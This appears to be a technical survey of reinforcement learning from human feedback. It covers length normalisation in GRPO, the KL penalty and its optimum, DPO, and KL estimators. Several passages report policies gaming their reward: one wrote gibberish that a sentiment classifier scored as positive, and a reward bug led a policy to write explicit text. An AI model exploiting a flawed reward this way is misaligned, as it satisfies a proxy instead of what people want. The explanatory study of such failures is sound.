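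GRPO originally averaged the loss over the tokens in each response. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this biases the policy's response length. Short correct responses get a larger positive update per token than long ones, so the policy learns to be brief when it is right. It also learns to write longer responses when it is wrong, because the penalty per token shrinks with length. With an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token response and −0.001 in a 1,000-token response.

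The policy-gradient formula sums the terms for all tokens without dividing by length. Liu and colleagues therefore divided by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by each response's length. Their version, Dr. GRPO, also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They found division by response length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, some older than GRPO. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence fills a context of fixed length and dividing by that length is harmless.

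Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer as rewards rose under both methods. When the reward gains slowed, responses kept growing with GRPO but levelled off with Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also produced much shorter wrong answers on test problems, without a loss of accuracy. These results cast doubt on the idea that longer responses are a sign of deeper reasoning, which is how many people interpreted the lengthening responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning. Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, so the comparison does not show how much of the effect comes from removing the division by length.

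Other studies point to a bias in the same direction. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers ran longer than right ones when a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained with per-response averaging. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it learned from both right and wrong answers than from right answers only. The size of the effect is less settled. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance within each step, but matters more in GSPO, a variant that limits updates by the probability of the whole response instead of each token.

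Dividing by length can, in an extreme case, make the policy worse at its task. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) gives an example with three possible outcomes: a failure after 100 steps (probability 10%), a success after 1 step (10%) and a success after 100 steps (80%). The division makes the short success count 100 times as much per step as the long one. The expected update lowers the policy's raw preference for failure, but lowers its raw preference for the long success almost four times as much. Since the probabilities must add up to 100%, failure becomes more likely.

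In this example, the reversal happens only if a short success is at least 33 times shorter than the other outcomes. Lengths must vary among the successes or among the failures; a difference in average length between the two groups is not enough. Schwab also simulated a longer training run, in which the length-normalised policy lost ground at first, then recovered and overtook the policy trained without the division. A biased update can therefore still lead to a better policy.

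### What later experiments found about token averaging

The most common alternative, used in DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, is to average over all tokens in the batch. Every token then has the same weight, so longer responses have more influence in total. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *Balanced Aggregation* that the balance between right and wrong answers then depends on their lengths. If wrong answers are on average twice as long as right ones, the part of the update that discourages mistakes gets twice the weight it would have at equal lengths. They call this a bias, although the undivided sum in the policy-gradient formula has the same property. The practical worry is instability, since a batch with many long failures can push the policy strongly away from its current behaviour.

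Huang and colleagues compared the rules on two Qwen models and two sets of mathematics problems. Token averaging reached the higher peak accuracy in three of the four comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points, but per-response averaging had the higher final accuracy in three of the four, by 0.8 to 2.7 points. Their own method averages over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, then weights the two groups by the number of responses in each. It had the best final accuracy in three comparisons and the best peak in only two, which is weaker than the consistent improvement they claim.

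The best choice also seems to depend on the starting model. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) tested two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Token averaging improved learning speed and peak accuracy for the base version, trained only to predict text. Per-response averaging did better on most datasets for the version trained to follow instructions.

Reports on stability conflict too. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) found fewer spikes in the loss and faster learning with token averaging. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a system for training multi-step agents, found that token averaging could become unstable late in training when a batch contained many long failures. It favours averaging within each rollout. In *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), one model's accuracy rose to 39% and collapsed to zero within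 15 steps even with token averaging, so per-response averaging cannot have been the only cause of the similar collapse in the main experiments.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) confuses the two kinds of averaging. It recommends per-response averaging to reduce rambling and credits the idea to Dr. GRPO, but Dr. GRPO removed the division by response length because it encouraged long wrong answers. Verma argues that token averaging spreads the penalty for a long wrong answer thinly over its many tokens. The weights above show that per-response averaging does this, while token averaging gives every token in the batch the same weight.

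The choice also affects the KL penalty when a system adds it to the loss, as GRPO does, instead of subtracting it from the reward. Lambert's sample code for GRPO applies the same averaging to each token's KL penalty as to the rest of its loss. With per-response averaging, a 500-token response that diverges by 0.05 nats per token therefore receives the same penalty as a 24-token response that diverges at the same rate, instead of one about 21 times as large.

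## The reference model and the KL penalty

Most RLHF systems train the policy to maximise the learned reward minus a charge for moving away from the reference model. For a single prompt $x$, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward. The KL penalty subtracts β units of reward for each nat of divergence from the reference model. At β = 0.1, a policy that diverges by 10 nats needs an expected reward at least 1 unit higher than the reference model's to keep the objective from falling.

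### The optimum

The best policy under this objective, already quoted from *Direct Preference Optimization*, is each response's reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled to sum to one. The proof, which omits $x$ for brevity, takes four steps.

1. The divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so both terms fit into one sum: $J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\big[r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\big]$.
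2. Since $r = \beta \ln e^{r/\beta}$, the bracket equals $-\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$.
3. The products $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ do not usually sum to one. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, gives a proper distribution, $\pi^*$.
4. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the sum gives $J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$.

Only the last term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when the policy equals $\pi^*$, and its value there is $\beta \ln Z$.

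Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and β is 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × $e^{r/\beta}$ | Best probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | 2.009 | 0.59 |

The products add up to 3.424, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The expected reward rises from 0.6 to 2.0, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.77 nats, so the objective is 1.23, compared with 0.60 for the reference model itself. Always answering C would earn a reward of 3, but the KL divergence would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats, so the objective would be only 0.70.

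At the optimum, the reward minus the penalty is the same for every answer. It is 3 − ln(0.587/0.1) for C and 0 − ln(0.175/0.6) for A, both of which equal 1.23. Moving a little probability from one answer to another therefore does not improve the objective.

Changing β changes how far the best policy moves:

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | Drift in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
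| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 2.00 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 2.86 | 1.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.30 |

The KL penalty discourages responses that are improbable under the reference model, but it rules out only those with a reference probability of exactly zero. If one answer is a million times less probable than another under the reference model, the optimal policy still gives them equal probability when the first answer's reward is 13.8β higher, or about 1.4 higher at β = 0.1.

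For real text, nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which gives about $10^{113}$ possible continuations of 24 tokens. Reinforcement learning searches for the optimum instead and may not reach it. Ziegler and colleagues tested whether it does on a task with a known reward, the output of a classifier that judged how positive a text was. They estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. After 2 million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the policy still earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different divergences, so β alone does not determine how far a policy moves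 from the reference model.

### From KL control to language models

The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward but pays for deviating from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network to predict the next note of a melody, kept a fixed copy as the prior, and trained another copy with rewards based on rules of music theory. Their objective was

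$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r]}{c} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}).$$

Multiplying it by the constant $c$ gives the modern objective with β equal to $c$.

A language model generates one token at a time, so it needs a rule for partial responses. Jaques and colleagues derived one in which the probability of each next token is proportional to its prior probability times the exponential of a value that summarises all the ways the sequence could continue. Suppose answers A and B in the example above begin with "Yes" and C begins with "No". After "Yes", the reference model generates A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. The value of "Yes" is the logarithm of the average of $e^r$ over those continuations, ln(⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 2.718), or 0.45. The value of "No" is 3. Multiplying the reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 by $e^{0.45}$ and $e^3$ and rescaling gives 41% for "Yes" and 59% for "No",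 which agrees with the probabilities for whole answers.

They also tried a simpler version, which added the log of the prior probability to the reward but left out the policy's own log probability. In the three-answer example, this gives A a score of ln 0.6 + 0 = −0.51, B a score of −0.20 and C a score of 0.70. The best policy then answers C every time, because nothing in the objective rewards variety. With the full KL penalty, the best policy answers C only 59% of the time.

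Listeners rated the tuned network's melodies as more pleasing than those of the original network. The method also raised the share of valid molecules when the network generated them as text strings. In both cases the researchers wrote the reward by hand and regarded it as incomplete, and the prior supplied what the reward left out.

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., 2019) applied the method to chatbots. The rewards came mostly from users' reactions, such as positive sentiment, longer conversations and laughter. The chatbots learned from a fixed set of 14,232 exchanges and could not try out new replies during training. The prior was a dialogue model trained on existing conversations. Because more than 40 models had produced the exchanges, the researchers also tested a prior that was a weighted average of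 several models' probabilities.

People then talked to the chatbots and rated them on five qualities, for a maximum total of 35. The three versions with a KL penalty scored between 14.0 and 14.7, and all the versions trained by reinforcement learning without one scored below 12. Averaging the priors made no clear difference, as the scores were 14.4 with averaging and 14.7 without, each with a margin of nearly 2. The trained chatbots drew better reactions from users than the prior itself but did not get higher quality ratings, which Jaques and colleagues attribute to rewards that only partly captured a good conversation.

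### Three purposes of the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues combined this objective with a reward model trained on comparisons. They give three reasons for the penalty:

- It works as an entropy bonus, keeping the policy's responses varied.
- It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid.
- In the tasks about writing style, it forms part of the task. Labellers judged only whether a continuation was happy or vividly descriptive, and the penalty was there to keep it coherent and on topic.

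They tested what happens without the KL penalty, again using the sentiment classifier as the reward. The policy reached an average score of about 8, which means that the classifier gave its text a 99.97% probability of being positive. But the text was gibberish, and the same string of words ("sound flowed instantly easily easily easily") appeared in reply to every prompt in the published samples.

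More evidence about the third purpose came from a bug that reversed the reward but left the penalty pulling towards natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write it whatever the prompt. The penalty kept the text fluent but did not constrain its content.

The strength of the penalty, β, was 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. In the style tasks, a controller adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near 10 nats for happy text and 6 nats for descriptive text.

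### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula for the best policy has the same form as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence for each response, and the best policy is the posterior.

The match is exact if the reward is the logarithm of a probability. Suppose $e^{r(y)}$ is the probability that response $y$ is inoffensive. With β = 1, the best policy is then the distribution of the reference model's responses given that they are inoffensive. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative. In the three-answer example, subtracting 3 from every reward meets this condition without changing the best policy. The probabilities of being inoffensive become 5% for A, 14% for B and 100% for C, and Bayes' rule gives 0.18,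 0.24 and 0.59 as before.

This reading explains why the penalty prevents collapse. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, even if the reward perfectly reflects what people want and the policy has explored every alternative. Korbak and colleagues consider this a flaw in the plain reinforcement learning objective, which treats a language model as a policy that should choose one best action. With the penalty, the target is a whole distribution, $\pi^*$, because maximising the objective is equivalent to minimising the divergence from $\pi^*$ (step 4 of the proof above).

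It also separates two ways training can fail. The target distribution may be wrong because the reward does not capture people's preferences, or training may fail to reach a good target. A developer can keep the target and change the method for reaching it, for instance by generating responses from the reference model and discarding unacceptable ones.

However, Bayes' rule does not show that the target is a good one. A reward model is still a proxy for people's preferences, and a policy can exploit its mistakes. Bayes' rule also requires each reward to be the log probability that a response is acceptable. With rewards fitted using the Bradley-Terry formula, the exponential of the difference between two rewards is instead the odds that a person prefers one response to the other. Subtracting a constant makes these rewards negative, but it does not turn them into log probabilities of being acceptable.

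The choice of β has no Bayesian justification either. Halving β squares $e^{r/\beta}$, which is equivalent to counting the same evidence twice. Setting β to 0.02 treats the reward model's score as 50 independent observations, although it is a single output of one network. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such settings. Their account also does not explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence in one set of experiments at Anthropic.

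Korbak and colleagues conclude more broadly that RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. They argue that maximising reward without a KL term makes language models degenerate, while other methods of matching a target work well without reinforcement learning. The first claim is weaker now that much training on reasoning tasks uses no reference model. Variety matters less when a problem has one right answer. They partly anticipate this objection, accepting that people may want only the best translation or summary, but reply that a full distribution still shows how uncertain the model is.

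### Entropy bonuses and step limits

Separating the penalised reward into its parts shows how it differs from an entropy bonus:

$$r(x,y) + \beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \beta \ln \pi(y \mid x).$$

On average, the last term is β times the policy's entropy, so it rewards variety. The middle term favours text that is probable under the reference model, which an entropy bonus does not do. With an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty and a coefficient of 1, the three-answer policy would settle at probabilities of 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, whatever the reference probabilities were. The difference between the penalty and the bonus is much greater for text, because nearly all strings of tokens are meaningless. When Ziegler and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus in the sentiment task, the policy still wrote gibberish, with slightly more varied words and an average score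 of about 8.

PPO's limit on each update, by contrast, is measured from the latest policy. Jaques and colleagues describe an earlier method that did the same by using the previous iteration's policy as its prior. Suppose each update maximises the reward minus 10 times the divergence from the previous policy. In the three-answer example, the first update moves the policy only 0.005 nats. But every update multiplies each answer's probability by another $e^{r/10}$. After ten updates the policy has reached the optimum for β = 1, and after a hundred it almost always answers C. Small steps only slow the collapse, whereas with a fixed reference model the policy stops changing once it reaches the optimum.

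### Pretraining data and the InstructGPT sweep

InstructGPT, the set of models that Ouyang and colleagues trained in 2022, used the KL penalty together with another restraint. The reference model was GPT-3 after supervised training on human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning made the policy worse at several standard tests, so the researchers added a third term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r - \beta \ln (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}\big[\ln \pi(x)\big].$$

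The new term rewards the policy for giving high probability to ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. The KL penalty instead uses the policy's own responses to the training prompts, and lowers the reward for those to which the reference model gives low probability. If the prompts rarely ask for translation, the penalty does little to directly protect the policy's ability to translate. The pretraining term covers every kind of text in the original data, including kinds that the prompts rarely ask for.

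The table shows scores for the largest model when its prompts included worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | With KL penalty | With KL penalty and pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a stronger KL penalty could restore the SQuADv2 and DROP scores lost during reinforcement learning. Using a 1.3-billion-parameter model and no pretraining data, they raised the KL coefficient β as far as 2.0, 100 times the default. The scores never fully recovered, and the reward fell considerably. Adding pretraining data with a coefficient γ of 20 or more did restore the scores, but it roughly doubled the training time.

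The penalty still mattered when pretraining data were included in training. In a separate sweep of β, human ratings were poor at both 0 and 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. These values are mainly of historical interest because they came from one reward model. The researchers had set that model's zero point but not the spread of its scores, and a different spread would have required a different β.

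The best values are also surprisingly small. At β = 0.02, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds under the optimal policy by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The trained policy almost certainly stopped far short of that optimum, so the length and speed of training must also have limited how far it moved.

### Direct preference optimisation

Ordinary RLHF starts with a reward and looks for the best policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula in the other direction, treating a policy as the optimum for some reward and working out what that reward must be. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

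$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute the sum in the last term, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. In the three-answer example, the log ratios are −1.23 for A, −0.23 for B and 1.77 for C. Each is 1.23 lower than the original reward, so the gap between C and B is still 2.

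*Direct Preference Optimization* substitutes these log ratios into the ordinary reward-model loss. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function. Training needs only the recorded comparisons and the two models' probabilities for them, with no new rollouts. The policy's log ratio, multiplied by β, serves as an implicit reward.

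At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, every implicit reward is zero, and the loss is ln 2 for every pair. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly. Without this weighting, the language model could degenerate. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or improved on existing methods in summarisation and dialogue.

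The method does not restrict which preferences a policy can represent. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves, under mild assumptions, that any reward function can be written as $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ for some policy $\pi$, after subtracting a suitable constant for each prompt. Comparisons do not determine this constant, but the reference model does, because the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its responses to each prompt must be 1 after the subtraction.

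β also has a different role in DPO. In ordinary RLHF, a developer can rescale the reward model's output before training the policy, whereas in DPO the comparisons determine the size of the implicit reward, and β converts it into a change in probability. If 90% of people prefer one response, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward difference of 2.2. The table shows how much the policy must change the odds between the two responses to produce that difference.

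| β | Change in log odds from the reference model | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 9 times |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 81 times |
| 0.1 | 22 | 3.5 billion times |

If the labels never disagree, the DPO loss has no finite optimum at any β, and neither does the loss for a separate reward model. Only the length of training and the limits of the network then stop the policy from moving further from the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL constraint is implicit in DPO's use of the reference model. The loss never measures the divergence on the policy's own responses. It depends only on the difference between two log ratios, so it can decrease while both responses become less probable, as long as the log probability of the rejected one falls further.

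### How much DPO depends on its reference model

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, rewrite the loss in a way that makes the reference model's influence clear. The predicted probability that a person prefers $y_w$ becomes

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(z - \gamma)\big), \qquad z = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \gamma = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

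Here γ is a margin for each pair (unrelated to the pretraining coefficient above). Suppose 90% of people prefer one response, β is 0.5, and the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, with γ = −10. The loss is lowest at $z$ = −10 + 4.4 = −5.6. At this value the policy fits the human judgements perfectly, yet it gives the rejected response about 270 times the probability of the preferred one. This is reasonable if the reference model's preference was well founded, but otherwise the error remains after training.

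The choice of reference therefore matters. *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends using the model that generated the responses people compared. If that model is unavailable, the developer can first train a model to imitate the preferred responses and use that instead, to reduce the mismatch between the reference model and the source of the data.

Later experiments suggest that the usual choice is not always the best. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarises another group's tests with Mistral 7B, scored on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of chatbot responses. Weakening the constraint raised the score from 12.36 to 16.25, but weakening it further made the results worse. Using a stronger, already preference-trained model as the reference raised the score to 20.25. A Llama 3 model did not work as well in that role, so the reference apparently needs to be compatible with the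 policy as well as strong. These results come from one small model and one benchmark, and the benefit of a stronger reference may partly come from the reference's own preference training.

*Pre-DPO* (2025) similarly proposes a "guiding" reference model to make better use of the training data. Lee and colleagues keep the reference model but adjust β for each pair, and their method outperformed ordinary DPO and most of its variants on general chatbot tests. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that, over repeated rounds of DPO, updates can continue in a biased direction once the reference model stops being a reliable anchor. It describes this as DPO's form of overoptimisation, because the policy can fit noisy comparisons too closely and write worse text even without a separate reward model to exploit.

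## How the KL penalty is estimated and where it is applied

The KL divergence between two language models is an average over every response the policy could write, which is far too many to compute exactly. Training programs therefore estimate it from the responses the policy generates, then either subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss. The choice of formula and where to apply it depend on each other, because a formula that measures the divergence accurately can still fail to restrain the policy if the program applies it in the wrong place.

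At a single position in a response, the exact calculation is feasible, because the program can sum over the vocabulary. But the probabilities at each position depend on the tokens before it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. The outer average covers all possible beginnings of a response, so programs can only approximate it by sampling. Most programs also replace the inner sum with a value computed from the sampled token alone, so they don't have to store a probability for every word in the vocabulary at every position. The resulting estimate is noisy and can even be negative. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a less noisy Rao–Blackwellised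 estimator, which computes the inner sum exactly at each position of a sampled response.

### Schulman's three estimators

The usual single-token formulas come from Schulman's (2020) blog post *Approximating KL Divergence*, which defines three estimators, k1, k2 and k3. All three use the ratio $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, where $y$ is a token sampled from the policy $\pi$.

| Estimator | Formula | Token's probability has doubled (ρ = 0.5) | Token's probability has halved (ρ = 2) |
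|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $-\ln\rho$ | 0.693 | −0.693 |
| k2 | $\tfrac12(\ln\rho)^2$ | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| k3 | $\rho - 1 - \ln\rho$ | 0.193 | 0.307 |

k1 is the log ratio from the definition of the divergence, so its average is exactly right. It is also noisy, because it is negative for every token that has become less probable. k2 is never negative and varies less, but its average is slightly wrong. k3 adds $\rho - 1$ to k1. The average of ρ over the policy's own samples is 1, so the addition leaves the average unchanged. It also tends to be low when k1 is high, which cancels much of the noise. Since $\ln\rho$ never exceeds $\rho - 1$, k3 is never negative.

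In the earlier yes/no example, the reference model gives each answer 50%, the policy gives yes 80%, and the true divergence is 0.193 nats. k1 and k3 both average 0.193, but k1 has a standard deviation of 0.55 and k3 has one of 0.20. k2 averages 0.172, which is 11% too low.

Schulman compared the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the distributions nearly coincided, with a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, while those of k2 and k3 were 1.42 times. Reducing the typical error to 10% would take about 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. At a divergence of 0.5, the three had similar standard deviations (2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the true value), but the average k2 estimate was off by 25%. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than the other two.

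*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025; not the group that introduced Dr. GRPO) disputes this as a general claim. If the policy has almost stopped producing an output that the reference model often produces, ρ is very large on the rare occasions when that output is sampled, and the variance of k3 can be infinite. A more basic objection is that Schulman was choosing a way to measure the divergence, whereas a penalty has to change the policy.

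### The gradient of an estimate

Training programs usually compute gradients automatically. It seems natural to put an unbiased estimate of the divergence in the loss and let the program differentiate it. For k1, this gives no penalty at all. The reference model does not depend on the policy's parameters, so the gradient of k1 is just $\nabla\ln\pi(y)$, and its average is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y) = \nabla\sum_y\pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

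The reference model no longer affects the updates. Each one lowers the probability of whichever tokens the policy sampled, and these changes cancel out on average, leaving only noise.

The calculation goes wrong because changing the policy's parameters has two effects on the divergence. It changes the log ratio of each response, and it changes how often each response occurs. For any estimator $k$ with the right average, the full gradient is

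$$\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla k\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[k\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)\big].$$

The gradient of the expected KL estimate has two terms, one from differentiating the estimate and one from differentiating the sampling probabilities. Adding the estimate to the loss produces only the first term. Subtracting it from the reward produces only the second, because a policy-gradient algorithm treats the reward as a fixed number that multiplies $\nabla\ln\pi$. With k1, the first term is zero in expectation, so subtracting the estimate from the reward gives the whole gradient.

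The table shows the number that multiplies $\nabla\ln\pi(y)$ for each combination. A positive number lowers the token's probability, and a negative one raises it.

| Estimator and placement | Probability has doubled | Probability has halved | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.69 | −0.69 | Correct |
| k2 in the loss | 0.69 | −0.69 | Correct |
| k3 in the loss | 0.50 | −1.00 | That of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ |
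| k1 in the loss | 1.00 | 1.00 | Zero |
| k3 in the reward | 0.19 | 0.31 | Correct gradient minus that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ |

k2 is the odd case, since its average value is wrong but its gradient is right. Differentiating half the square of the log ratio gives the log ratio times $\nabla\ln\pi$, exactly as when k1 is in the reward.

k3 in the loss, the combination used in GRPO, pulls the policy towards the reference model but minimises the divergence with the two models swapped. Papers disagree on whether to call this the forward or the reverse KL. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call the effect incidental, because it comes entirely from the term that Schulman added to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any number λ leaves the average value of the estimate correct but multiplies the pull on the policy by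 λ.

With a reward, the swapped divergence has a different optimal policy from the intended penalty, $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda^* - r(y))$, where the constant $\lambda^*$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the earlier three-answer example with β = 1, answers A, B and C have probabilities of 0.19, 0.14 and 0.67 under this policy, compared with 0.18, 0.24 and 0.59 under the intended penalty. The gap widens as β falls. At β = 0.1, answer A still has a probability of 2%, compared with less than one in a trillion under the intended penalty.

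The two gradients also differ when a token's probability has changed a lot from the reference model's. For a token that has become 100 times more probable, the multiplier is 4.6 with k2 in the loss but only 0.99 with k3. For one that has become 100 times less probable, it is −4.6 with k2 and −99 with k3. Liu and colleagues therefore expect k3 to restrain the policy only weakly where it has become more confident than the reference model, and to cause occasional very large updates where it has become less confident. They also mention a bounded alternative from the MiniMax-01 language model, in which the multiplier is the difference between the token's probabilities under the policy and the reference model, and so always lies between −1 and 1.

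k3 in the reward is worse than its accuracy as an estimate would suggest. In the yes/no example, the penalty is 0.10 when the policy answers yes and 0.58 when it answers no. The policy can reduce its average penalty by answering yes even more often, which takes it further from the reference model.

### What else the placement changes

PPO-style systems usually subtract β times k1 from the reward at each token, as in Lambert's formula, and then compute advantages. GRPO-style systems compute advantages from the reward alone and add β times k3 to the loss. This choice affects both the gradient and which tokens are penalised for later divergence.

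Suppose a response can begin with "Yes" or "No", and the policy gives each word the same probability as the reference model does. After "Yes" the two models agree, but after "No" the policy's text diverges by 5 nats. A penalty in the loss corrects the later tokens but doesn't change the probability of "No", because the models already agree on that token. A penalty in the reward is summed over the rest of the response, so "No" is also penalised by 5β, and the policy learns to begin with "No" less often.

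Tang and Munos point out that summing separate token losses gives only part of the gradient for whole responses, even with k2. With k3, the sum is not even part of the gradient of a standard divergence between whole responses, because the preceding tokens are sampled from the policy. A true estimate of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ needs samples from the reference model, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives separate formulas for that case.

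A penalty in the reward also passes through any later normalisation, which changes its effective strength, while a separate loss term does not.

Some researchers avoid k1 because it can be negative. *MDPO* (2025), which trains diffusion language models (models that write by gradually filling in masked text), warns that k1 could reward the policy for "negative divergences". When k1 is in the reward, this is not a problem for the average update, because the negative values raise the probability of tokens that have become too rare. But *MDPO* puts its penalty in the loss, where k1 would fail, and uses k2 because it is simple and performed about as well as k3 in preliminary runs.

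The same choices arise in distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher and uses the teacher as the reference. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) uses the negative of k1 as the reward and rejects k2 and k3 for this purpose. *KDRL* (2025), which combines distillation with reinforcement learning, reports the same trade-off between k2 and k3 in the loss, where k3 estimates the KL divergence correctly but gives the wrong gradient, while k2 gives the right gradient but the wrong estimate.

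### Experiments with the estimators

Tang and Munos first tested the gradients on a toy problem with 100 possible outputs, where they could compute the exact answer. Differentiating k1 made the divergence grow, probably because the noise moved the policy at random. Putting k3 in the loss reduced the divergence, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When they added a reward, k3 in the loss led to the optimum of the swapped divergence, as the theory predicts.

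Tang and Munos then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the reference solution. With β at 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient reached about the same reward at any given divergence from the reference model. With k1 in the loss, the policy diverged the most for a given reward at every β tested. They suggest that k3 did well because the policy stayed close to the reference model, where the forward and reverse KL divergences are nearly equal.

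The difference was clear when the models started far apart. In an experiment that distilled a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into the 8-billion-parameter one, using k3 in the loss reduced the intended divergence only slightly. The correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily, and gradients for the whole response reduced it faster.

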